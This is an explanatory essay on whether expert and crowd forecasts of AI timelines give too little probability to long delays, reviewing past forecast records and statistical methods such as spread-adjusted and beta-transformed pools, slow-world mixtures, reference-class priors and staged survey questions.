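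Participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against median forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50. The forecasters overestimated progress in these industries, which had to build plants, even though they underestimated progress in software that improved with each new model.

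Evidence of thin tails in AI forecasts comes from a Metaculus tournament that the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had resolved clearly. He found that the community's forecasts were too low for benchmark scores and too high for growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, but were not biased overall.

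The forecasts that were too optimistic, however, missed by a wide margin. When a result fell short of the median, it was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the curves had been calibrated, only one in five of those results would have been that low. Prieto's test for overall bias could easily have missed this, because with 69 questions, about a quarter of all results could fall below the 10th percentile without the test detecting a bias.

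Of these records, this comes closest to showing that AI forecasters give slow progress too little probability. But the questions were about quantities on set dates, mostly no more than a few years away, and some had little to do with AI. One group was about the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

The AI Futures Project found that events have run at 70 to 90% of the pace in AI 2027. At that pace, developments that take two years in the scenario would take between 27 and 34 months. The result depends on which measures the group includes and how it combines them. The group's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research is especially far behind the scenario, partly because it has since lowered its estimate of the initial speedup. Its largest error concerned how prominent AI would be in public opinion. The early-2026 chapter, on the automation of coding,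 held up well. The group saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects, as it does in the mid-2026 chapter.

AI 2027 describes faster progress than its authors expected, so events can run behind the scenario without running behind their forecasts. They set the scenario close to the year they thought most likely, which was earlier than their medians. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then 2028. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, more than a year later than his model's, because he had added time for mistakes in the model. Progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace is well within the range of their forecasts, and it gives no information about the decades after 2030, when the long delays would occur.

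### Why a sound forecast can keep slipping

A forecast date can keep moving later even when the forecaster is unbiased, though people often take this as proof of bias. Suppose a milestone has a constant 20.6% chance of arriving each year, which makes the median wait three years. After a year without arrival, the median is still three years away, so the date has moved one year later. If the forecast is exactly right, there is a 79% chance that the date moves later after the first year and a 31% chance that it does so five years in a row.

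The forecaster's possible updates still average out to her starting probability. She starts with a 50% chance that the milestone arrives within the original three years, including a 21% chance that it arrives in the first. If the first year passes without it, she lowers the 50% to 37%, and if it arrives, she raises it to 100%. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives 0.79 × 37% + 0.21 × 100%, or about 50%. But the question closes when the milestone arrives, so anyone who browses the open questions sees only the forecasts that were lowered.

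As time passes without the predicted event, the median of a wide forecast moves later by more than the median of a narrow one. If a lognormal forecast has a median of three years, one year without arrival moves the median date later by about ten days when the spread (sigma) is 0.5, seven months when it is 1, and 20 months when it is 1.5. A median that moves later quickly can therefore be a sign that the forecaster gave long delays plenty of probability from the start.

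Metaculus's question about "weakly general AI" asks when one system will be able to pass a Turing test, do well on a university entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play a video game. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* records a community median of 2028 in October 2022. By August 2025 the median had moved earlier, to April 2027, and by July 2026 it had moved later, to August 2028.

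In that last change, the median slipped 16 months in 11 months, more than it would under a constant yearly chance. A lognormal forecast with a median of 20 months and a spread of about 1.4 would slip that far just because the milestone had not arrived. The community's forecast may have been that wide, or forecasters may have changed their minds about the technology or about how strictly the question's tests would apply. The group of forecasters may also have changed. The median for Metaculus's harder question about general AI had fallen from 2040 in October 2022 to July 2032, then moved only to October 2032 over the same 11 months.

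Alexander discusses Platt's Law, an old joke that powerful AI is always 30 years away. He suspects that people pick a distance that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. But someone who gave AI a constant 2.3% chance of arriving each year would also say "30 years" every time, and she would be consistent. If she were right, there would still be a one-in-four chance that AI would not have arrived after 60 years, so giving the same answer for that long would be only moderate evidence against her.

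The ESPAI task forecasts can help separate habit from sound updating. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for a typical task moved three years later. That shift alone could reflect good forecasting, though only 45 of the 740 respondents in 2022 had taken part before. But the date for winning at poker moved eight years later even though a program had already won. New evidence could not have justified that change, so on this task at least, respondents seem to have judged how far off success was by how hard the task sounded.

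Forecasts of HLMI have moved in the opposite direction. Portfolio gives pooled medians of 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in late 2024. The median wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, even though the passage of time without HLMI would by itself have pushed the date later. Respondents evidently came to think the 2016 date was too late. They could be overreacting to recent progress, and only the arrival of HLMI, or a very long wait for it, can show whether they are.

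### What it would take to find a thin tail

To show that tails are too thin, an analyst needs many forecasts of the same kind whose 90% dates have passed, and must find that clearly more than 10% of the events had not happened by those dates. With 20 independent forecasts, five or more late arrivals would be suspicious, because calibrated forecasters would have that many only 4% of the time. But if the true share of late arrivals were 20%, twice what forecasters had stated, 20 forecasts would include five or more only 37% of the time. With 100 forecasts, the equivalent threshold is 16 late arrivals, and the analyst would detect the same error 87% of the time.

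Those figures assume that the milestones are independent. A single chip shortage could delay dozens of them, just as ChatGPT brought several forward, so 100 AI milestones may contain no more information than 20 unrelated ones. The forecasts also have to come from different periods, or the test will measure how one period happened to go. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses one of the AI Digest's yearly surveys, and LEAP adds new questions every month. These collections will eventually be large enough to test short-range forecasts, but only with tails a few years long.

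Scoring past forecasts also requires someone to decide what happened. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) finds that, in the data behind AI forecasts, new versions of benchmarks do not always keep the old scale, testing procedures change, and a few sources supply many of the repeated measurements. Judging tasks by hand is no more reliable. In one table in Alexander's essay, AI can transcribe speech as well as a person by 2022, but in another it still cannot.

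### From narrow tests to HLMI

No calibration record exists for milestones as broad as HLMI. ESPAI has collected thousands of HLMI forecasts, but one event will resolve them all, so they will largely be right or wrong together. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who are well calibrated on precise short-range questions may be badly calibrated on vague long-range ones. They also cite a study of 95 past predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts' predictions or from predictions that had already failed.

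HLMI covers every task, so it arrives only when AI acquires the last ability, however early the others come. The benchmark record may therefore be weak evidence against a thick right tail, because forecasters can underestimate how soon AI will acquire particular abilities without underestimating how soon HLMI will arrive. Levermore judged that by 2023 AI had moved faster than the experts expected in writing and coding, but more slowly in robotics and game playing. Early success at writing does not bring HLMI closer if robotics holds it back, unless AI that can write and code also speeds up research on robots.

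Benchmarks may also be a biased sample of abilities, because tests are easiest to build for tasks with clear answers, and companies then work to improve their scores. Prieto's results are consistent with AI doing surprisingly well on benchmarks while its wider effects lag behind, though he doubts that the tournament's other measures captured those effects well.

Broad milestones are also hard to score because forecasters' answers about them conflict. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, and a 75% chance by 2100. In a follow-up survey that defined AGI as cheap AI able to replace human labour fully, or an equally profound transformation, superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%. The definitions differ, but Hadshar considers the forecasters' views inconsistent. If AGI arrived in 2065,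 the tournament forecasts would look reasonable and the survey forecast far too sceptical.

The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. If he has, the superforecasters' score will suffer badly. If he has not, the result will favour the superforecasters over the experts by a ratio of only 0.99 to 0.91, and it will not test the superforecasters' estimate of a 25% chance that he still won't have done so by 2100.

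## Methods for correcting tails that are too thin

No outcomes yet show whether the tails of AI timelines are too thin, or by how much. Forecasters who suspect that the tails are too thin can stretch a pooled curve by an amount calculated from past errors, mix in a scenario with slower progress, add a margin by judgement, start from the history of other technologies, or ask about late dates separately. Statisticians have tested the first method on weather and share prices, but it is hard to apply to AI because it needs many resolved forecasts.

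### Stretching the pooled curve

Gneiting and Ranjan, who showed that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide, studied two ways to adjust its width. The spread-adjusted linear pool keeps each forecaster's median, mᵢ, and stretches or shrinks the rest of her curve by a factor c before averaging:

F_spread(t) = Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(mᵢ + (t − mᵢ)/c).

With c = 1 this is the ordinary linear pool. A value above 1 widens every forecast, and a value below 1 narrows it.

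Stretching a forecast in years does not suit waiting times, because it can put probability on dates that have already passed. In the invented panel of three forecasters with medians of 4, 10 and 30 years, a stretch factor c of 1.5 would put a 3% chance on the milestone having arrived before today. An analyst can avoid this by stretching the logarithm of the wait instead, which for a lognormal curve means multiplying its spread by c.

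The beta-transformed linear pool leaves the individual curves alone and adjusts their average:

F_beta(t) = B(Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(t); α, β).

B(x; α, β) is the cumulative curve of the beta distribution, and it converts one probability into another. If α and β are both 1, the probability stays the same. Equal values widen the pooled forecast if they are below 1 and narrow it if they are above 1. Making α larger than β moves the median later, so the method can also correct a median that is too early.

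The next table applies both methods to the three-forecaster panel, stretching on the logarithmic scale.

| Adjustment | Chance of a wait under 2 years | Median | Chance of a wait over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear pool) | 4.3% | 10.3 years | 6.7% |
| c = 1.5 | 8.6% | 10.5 years | 10.8% |
| c = 0.77 | 2.2% | 10.2 years | 4.5% |
| α = β = 0.5 | 13.2% | 10.3 years | 16.7% |
| α = β = 1.5 | 1.5% | 10.3 years | 2.9% |

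Widening the forecast raises the chance of both very early and very late arrival, so with these settings neither method corrects only for neglected delay.

To choose the values, the analyst collects past forecasts whose outcomes are known and finds the c, or the α and β, that would have given them the highest total log score. Gneiting and Ranjan did this for three sets of forecasts and then tested the results on new cases. The first set was a simulation of three calibrated forecasts, each based on some shared information and some that the others did not use. The second combined eight weather models' forecasts of the maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport two days ahead, and the third combined two models of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index. The table gives the fitted values and the variance of the pooled curve's value at the outcome, which should be about 0.083. Lower figures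 mean the pool is too wide.

| Forecasts | Training cases | c | α, β | Linear pool | Spread-adjusted | Beta-transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 500 | 0.78 | 1.49, 1.44 | 0.066 | 0.081 | 0.084 |
| Temperature | 500 | 0.77 | 1.47, 1.47 | 0.057 | 0.070 | 0.072 |
| Share returns | 4,133 | 0.94 | 1.10, 1.08 | 0.079 | 0.083 | 0.084 |

Both adjustments also improved the log score on new cases, from −2.010 to about −1.96 for temperature, but only from 3.469 to 3.470 for share returns.

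Every fitted value narrowed the pool, so the tests are good evidence that the methods can correct a pool that is too wide, but little evidence of how well they would correct one that is too narrow. The temperature test did involve a large widening before pooling, because each weather model produced a single temperature with no range. Gneiting and Ranjan used past errors to turn each temperature into a bell curve with a standard deviation of about two degrees, and these curves were slightly too wide. They suggest that correcting individual forecasts first may help whenever all of them are too narrow. Someone with a long list of a forecaster's past headline years and the actual dates could do the same for AI.

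The fitted values are unreliable when there are few past outcomes. In the simulation, 500 cases gave c a standard error of 0.03. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so with 20 cases it would be about 0.15, too large to tell a c of 1.2 from a c of 1. Gneiting and Ranjan recommend the plain linear pool when training data are scarce. They also prove that if all the forecasters' medians are far off in the same direction, no choice of c and weights gives the pool the right dispersion.

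### Nineteen autumns of frost

Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, tested pooling on forecasts of how long it will take for something to happen, which is also the form of an AI timeline. They forecast the first hard freeze of the autumn, meaning a day with a mean temperature below 0 °C, at 103 places in Norway and nearby parts of Fennoscandia. They combined about 150 runs of seasonal weather models, started on 1 September, with 11 runs started on 30 September that looked only 46 days ahead.

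Some runs ended before the temperature fell below zero, and Cunen and colleagues treated these as censored. They fitted a lognormal curve to each source's dates and then pooled the two curves. For each year from 1999 to 2018, they fitted the pooling weights and any other adjustments to the other 19 years. The table gives average errors, and lower is better. For the "corrected" forecasts, Cunen and colleagues first adjusted the temperatures to match the average and spread of past observations.

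| Forecast | Corrected | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| Past freeze dates only | 0.0753 | 0.0753 |
| Seasonal models only | 0.0748 | 0.0941 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.0747 | 0.0918 |
| Linear pool, fitted weight | 0.0723 | 0.0837 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 0.0760 | 0.0745 |

With corrected forecasts, the linear pool with a fitted weight did best of the methods tested, and the beta-transformed pool did worse than a forecast based only on past freeze dates. Cunen and colleagues attribute the beta-transformed pool's poor result to fitting three parameters to only 19 outcomes. With raw forecasts, however, it was the only combination that beat the forecast from past dates. AI timelines resemble the raw forecasts because nobody has been able to correct them against a track record, so recalibration might help them a great deal if the data existed.

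In the same paper's simulations, the linear pool was too wide and the three-parameter pools were well calibrated with 1,000 training years, but the three-parameter pools were too narrow with only 20. One of these, a new method called the Gaussian pool, converts each probability to a position on a standard bell curve, averages the positions, and then shifts and rescales the result. Replacing the bell curve in the last step with the heavier-tailed Student's t distribution, to allow for the small sample, greatly improved its calibration. Recalibrating AI timelines from a short record without a similar allowance could make the tails thinner.

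Nineteen outcomes per place is a small sample for a weather study, but far more than AI forecasters have for any broad milestone. The first freeze happens every year, usually within three months of the forecast, whereas human-level AI will arrive at most once. Meteorologists can also run a current model from the weather conditions of 1999 and treat the result as a forecast made in 1999. A panel of AI researchers can't produce an equivalent forecast, because their knowledge of what has happened since 1999 would influence their answers.

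AI forecasters could use narrower milestones, such as the 32 tasks in the 2016 ESPAI, as training data, but they would have to assume that people misjudge the date of laundry folding in the same way as the date of HLMI. Methods that adjust each part of the curve separately would need even more data. *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2024) presents a method that can give a forecast more weight in some parts of the range than in others, so in principle a person with a good record on late dates could count for more there. On wind-speed forecasts, this method was 20 to 30% more accurate than an equally weighted linear pool. Performance weighting from calibration questions avoids waiting for AI milestones, but it assumes that skill on other subjects carries over.

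### Mixing in a slow world

A forecaster without outcomes can add the missing delays directly, with the same formula that restores a slowdown excluded by a stated condition. If q is the chance of a world in which progress is much slower than the panel assumed, and D(t) is the survival curve in that world, the corrected curve is

S′(t) = (1 − q) × S(t) + q × D(t).

The linear pool of the three forecasts gives a 6.7% chance of a wait over 50 years. If D has a weight q of 20% and gives a 50% chance of a wait that long, the corrected chance is 0.8 × 6.7% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 15%.

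| Chance of a slow world, q | D(50) = 20% | D(50) = 50% | D(50) = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| 10% | 8% | 11% | 14% |
| 20% | 9% | 15% | 21% |
| 40% | 12% | 24% | 36% |

The method needs no past data, but the result depends largely on two numbers the forecaster has guessed, q and D. The increase equals q × (D − S), so a small chance of a severe delay can add as much as a large chance of a moderate one. With the 15% estimate as the starting point, raising q by ten percentage points adds about four points to the tail, and raising D by ten adds two.

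Forecasters can check their choice of D by working out what it implies. If a slow world adds 20 years to every date the panel expected, D(50) is only 18% and the corrected tail is 9%. If it doubles every wait, D(50) is 23% and the tail is 10%. For D(50) to reach 50%, the slow world has to add 40 years to every date or make every wait almost five times as long. A chip shortage or a brief political pause would not cause delays that long, but the exhaustion of current methods might.

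The pooling rule matters much less after this correction. Adding the same slow world raises the panel's tail from 0.2% to 10% under the geometric mean of odds, compared with 15% under the linear pool. Forecasters who cannot agree on a pooling rule may therefore gain more by discussing q and D than by debating the rule.

Some panelists may already have allowed for the slow world, in which case the formula counts it twice. Suppose the pooled 6.7% already includes a 5% chance of a slow world with D at 50%. The rest of the forecast then has a tail of 4.4%, and raising the chance of the slow world to 20% gives a corrected tail of 13.5% instead of 15.4%. Survey organisers could reduce this double counting by asking respondents which delays they considered.

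### Margins added by judgement

The AI Futures Project's forecasters adjust their own model's results without a formula. The model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland's was 2030, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. According to the AI Futures Project, he thought in August 2026 that 2030 looked more accurate. He also lengthened his forecast for an automated coder to allow for such mistakes, but by less, because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

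A margin of this kind is easy to add and can cover errors that nobody has identified. In this case, titotal later found some of them. But Lifland's success is only one example, and he judged it himself before the superhuman coder had arrived.

Halstead adjusted probabilities instead of a median. He cut the model's probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. If none exists in January 2030, the model's probabilities imply about a two-in-three chance that one will arrive within the next five years, while his imply an even chance.

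Halstead's adjustment is close to a slow-world mixture. Suppose that in the slow world no automated coder arrives before 2035, so D is 100% at both dates. Raising the survival probability from 30% to 40% then requires a q of 14%, and raising it from 10% to 20% requires 11%. He acted roughly as if he gave such a world a one-in-eight chance. Stating the margin as the probability of a slow world would let other people debate it.

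He considered reasons for a shorter timeline as well as reasons for delay. Preliminary tests suggested that an AI system had matched human experts at choosing promising research directions on certain tasks, which made him think automated coding might be nearer. He had also become more optimistic about investment since the group last updated its inputs. He weighed these against his worries about poor judgement and misaligned behaviour, along with unknown problems. The main weakness of adjusting by judgement is that another person could weigh the same list and move the forecast the other way. Forecasters can at least publish the figures from before and after the adjustment, as this group did, so that others can later check whether the margins helped.

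### Starting from other technologies

Reference-class forecasting bases the allowance for delay on the record of similar cases instead of the forecaster's own judgment. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects, finds how long each took compared with its original estimate, and applies that spread of ratios to the new project. For example, if a fifth of comparable technologies took more than three times as long as expected, a panel with a median of ten years would give at least a 20% chance to a wait of over 30 years, even if its members couldn't think of what might cause such a delay.

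A reference class used to estimate the chance of a long delay has to include technologies that were never finished. In a hypothetical class of 30 technologies, engineers finished 20, four of them after more than three times the expected wait, and never finished the other ten despite trying for at least that long. Someone who counted only the finished technologies would put the chance of such a delay at 20%, but the chance across the full class is 14 in 30, or 47%. Histories of technology mostly cover inventions that worked, so a forecaster who chooses the class carelessly can make the tail thinner instead of correcting it.

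Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the same outside view to AGI, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money. He asked what someone should believe who knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that it had not yet produced AGI. His starting point was Laplace's rule of succession. If each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and every chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, then after n failures the chance of success next year is 1/(n + 2). After 64 failures that is 1/66. The chance of 16 more failures is

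(65/66) × (66/67) × … × (80/81) = 65/81 = 80%,

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejected this result because the rule implies that researchers had an even chance of building AGI in their first year. He replaced the 50% with a much lower first-trial probability, 1/X, chosen so that the chance of success in the first X years is about half. After n years without AGI, the chance of m more is

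(X − 1 + n)/(X − 1 + n + m).

The table gives his 2036 forecasts and extends the same formula to a wait of 50 years from 2026, after 70 failures.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, as seen in 2020 | No AGI within 50 years, as seen in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 59% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 77% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 88% |
| 1/1,000 | 1% | 96% |

Every version gives a far thicker tail than the 6.7% in the invented panel. The tail becomes thinner if a trial is defined as a fixed percentage increase in research effort or computing power, because a growing field completes many such trials in a year. With a first-trial probability equivalent to 1/300 a year, Davidson's chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8% when he counts researchers' work, and to 15% when he counts computing power. His central estimate, which combines these methods and puts a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible,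 is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

The argument over this method is mostly about which technologies AGI resembles. Davidson considered classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and developments that transform work and society. He favours first-trial probabilities between 1/1,000 and 1/100, and calls the choice of class highly subjective. A reader of Open Philanthropy's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same prior should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age. This comparison is a useful test because anyone who would give those technologies very different odds must be using knowledge that the reference class leaves out, and may have similar knowledge about AI.

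In a comment on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, which explains Davidson's report, one critic called the approach useless because AI research has no clear first trial to assign a probability to. Davidson replies that the trials need not be real. They are a way to generate a family of curves for the total effort AGI requires, and he thinks the family is flexible enough. This answers the objection to the mathematics, but someone still has to choose a curve, and the first-trial probability affects the result more than anything else.

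Davidson offers his result as a prior to be updated on evidence about AI itself, so a forecaster who used it unchanged would ignore what today's systems can do. The forecaster could instead use it as the slow world in the mixture. With D at 88% and q at 20%, the invented panel's 50-year tail becomes 23%. When Epoch AI asked its staff how much they trusted five models of AI timelines, one gave Davidson's a weight of 50% and another gave it 8%. Using those figures as q would make the tail 47% or 13%. Epoch AI suggests that the long tails of outside-view models correspond to futures in which AI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has foreseen. On that reading, the staff disagree about how likely such futures are.

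### Asking about survival in stages

A survey can also ask respondents to suppose that the delay has already happened. After giving her chance of arrival by 2040, a respondent answers a second question: if the milestone has not arrived by 2040, what is the chance that it arrives by 2060? A third might cover 2100. If her answers are h₁, h₂ and h₃, then

S(2100) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × (1 − h₃).

Suppose a respondent gives a 60%, 50% and 40% chance of arrival in three successive periods, each time assuming the milestone has not arrived earlier. These answers leave a 12% chance that it has not arrived by 2100. They give the analyst three points on the curve, and the respondent's judgment, rather than the formula used to fit the curve, determines whether the chance of arrival rises or falls after a long wait.

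To answer the second question, respondents have to imagine that AI has not arrived by 2040, in which case the reasoning behind the early dates was probably flawed. A member of the AI Futures Project made a similar point when a reader asked whether another year of data would reduce the group's uncertainty. The member replied that it usually should, but that uncertainty could grow if arrival starts to look later, partly because computing power and the research workforce are likely to grow more slowly in later years. Respondents answering the first question have little reason to consider this slowdown.

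Experiments with separate end points and full-range bins indirectly support staging, because those formats also made people consider extreme values. ESPAI could test staged questions about AI timelines by assigning them to a random half of respondents, as it did when testing its two existing formats. This would show whether staging thickens the tail, but checking whether the thicker tail was accurate would require data on actual outcomes.

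When a survey splits the period up to a fixed date, such as 2100, into stages and asks about each one on the condition that AI has not yet arrived, the number of stages can distort the answer. A respondent who has no idea and says 50% every time leaves a 25% chance that AI has still not arrived by 2100 if there are two stages, 12.5% if there are three and about 6% if there are four. Adding conditional questions can therefore thin the tail, although adding bins for late dates tends to thicken it.

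Analysts can make the tail too thin again when they pool the answers. Suppose one panelist gives a 10% chance that AGI won't arrive by 2040 and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance that it still won't arrive by 2060. Another gives 70% and 80%. Multiplying each panelist's two answers gives a 2% and a 56% chance of a wait beyond 2060, which average 29%. Averaging the panelists' answers to each question first, then multiplying, gives 40% × 50%, or 20%. People who expect a delay to 2040 usually also expect a longer one after it, so the analyst should multiply each person's answers before pooling, as with LEAP's two-part AGI question.

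### What too much tail costs

Adding probability to late dates means taking it from earlier ones. In the slow-world example, D(50) is 50% if every wait is 4.85 times as long in the slow world. Giving that world a 20% weight moves the panel's median from 10.3 to 14 years and lowers the chance of arrival within five years from 26% to 21%. A government that relied on the corrected curve would see a fifth less reason to prepare for the next five years. Stretching each curve around its own median avoids this loss because it takes probability from the middle dates and adds it to both early and late ones.

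Some recent forecasts now look too cautious. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the group had published its new model, and Lifland's median moved by a similar amount. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that a mid-January prediction about METR's time horizons already seemed clearly too conservative by early March. Adding another year to these forecasts would have made them worse by the forecasters' own later judgement. But these errors concern the centre of the forecast and the next few years. A forecaster who underestimates progress by 2028 can still give too little probability to delays lasting until 2080.

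Scoring rules charge for needless width. One common rule, the continuous ranked probability score, measures the gap between the forecast and a curve that jumps from 0 to 1 on the actual arrival date, T:

CRPS = ∫ [F(t) − 1(t ≥ T)]² dt.

The term 1(t ≥ T) is 0 before the arrival date and 1 from then on. Lower scores are better. Like the log score, this rule rewards forecasters for stating their true beliefs, as Allen and colleagues explain.

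The penalty for getting a forecast's width wrong depends on the scoring rule. Suppose arrival dates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years, and a forecaster has the right centre. With the right width, the forecast has an average CRPS of 5.6 years. Halving the width raises this to 6.1 and doubling it raises it to 6.6, so CRPS penalises the wide forecast more. The log score penalises the narrow forecast more, because it is harsher on confident mistakes. Halving the width worsens the average log score by 0.81, and doubling it worsens the score by 0.32. A forecaster who wants protection against rare, extreme delays will prefer the log score, while one who cares about the typical distance from the right date may prefer CRPS.

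The slow-world mixture raises the probability that the wait will exceed 50 years from 6.7% to 15.4%. This improves the log score by 0.83 if the wait is that long and worsens it by 0.10 if it isn't, so the correction improves the expected score if the true chance is above about 10.5%. The forecaster's 15% could therefore be somewhat too high and the correction would still help, but if the original 6.7% was accurate, she would have done better on average without the correction.

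She can limit the damage by changing only the part of the curve she distrusts. The panel's linear pool gives a 29% chance of a wait over 20 years and, if so, a 23% chance that the wait exceeds 50. Raising the second figure to 50% increases the overall chance of a wait over 50 years to 14.6%, almost as much as the slow-world mixture does. It leaves every probability for the first 20 years unchanged.
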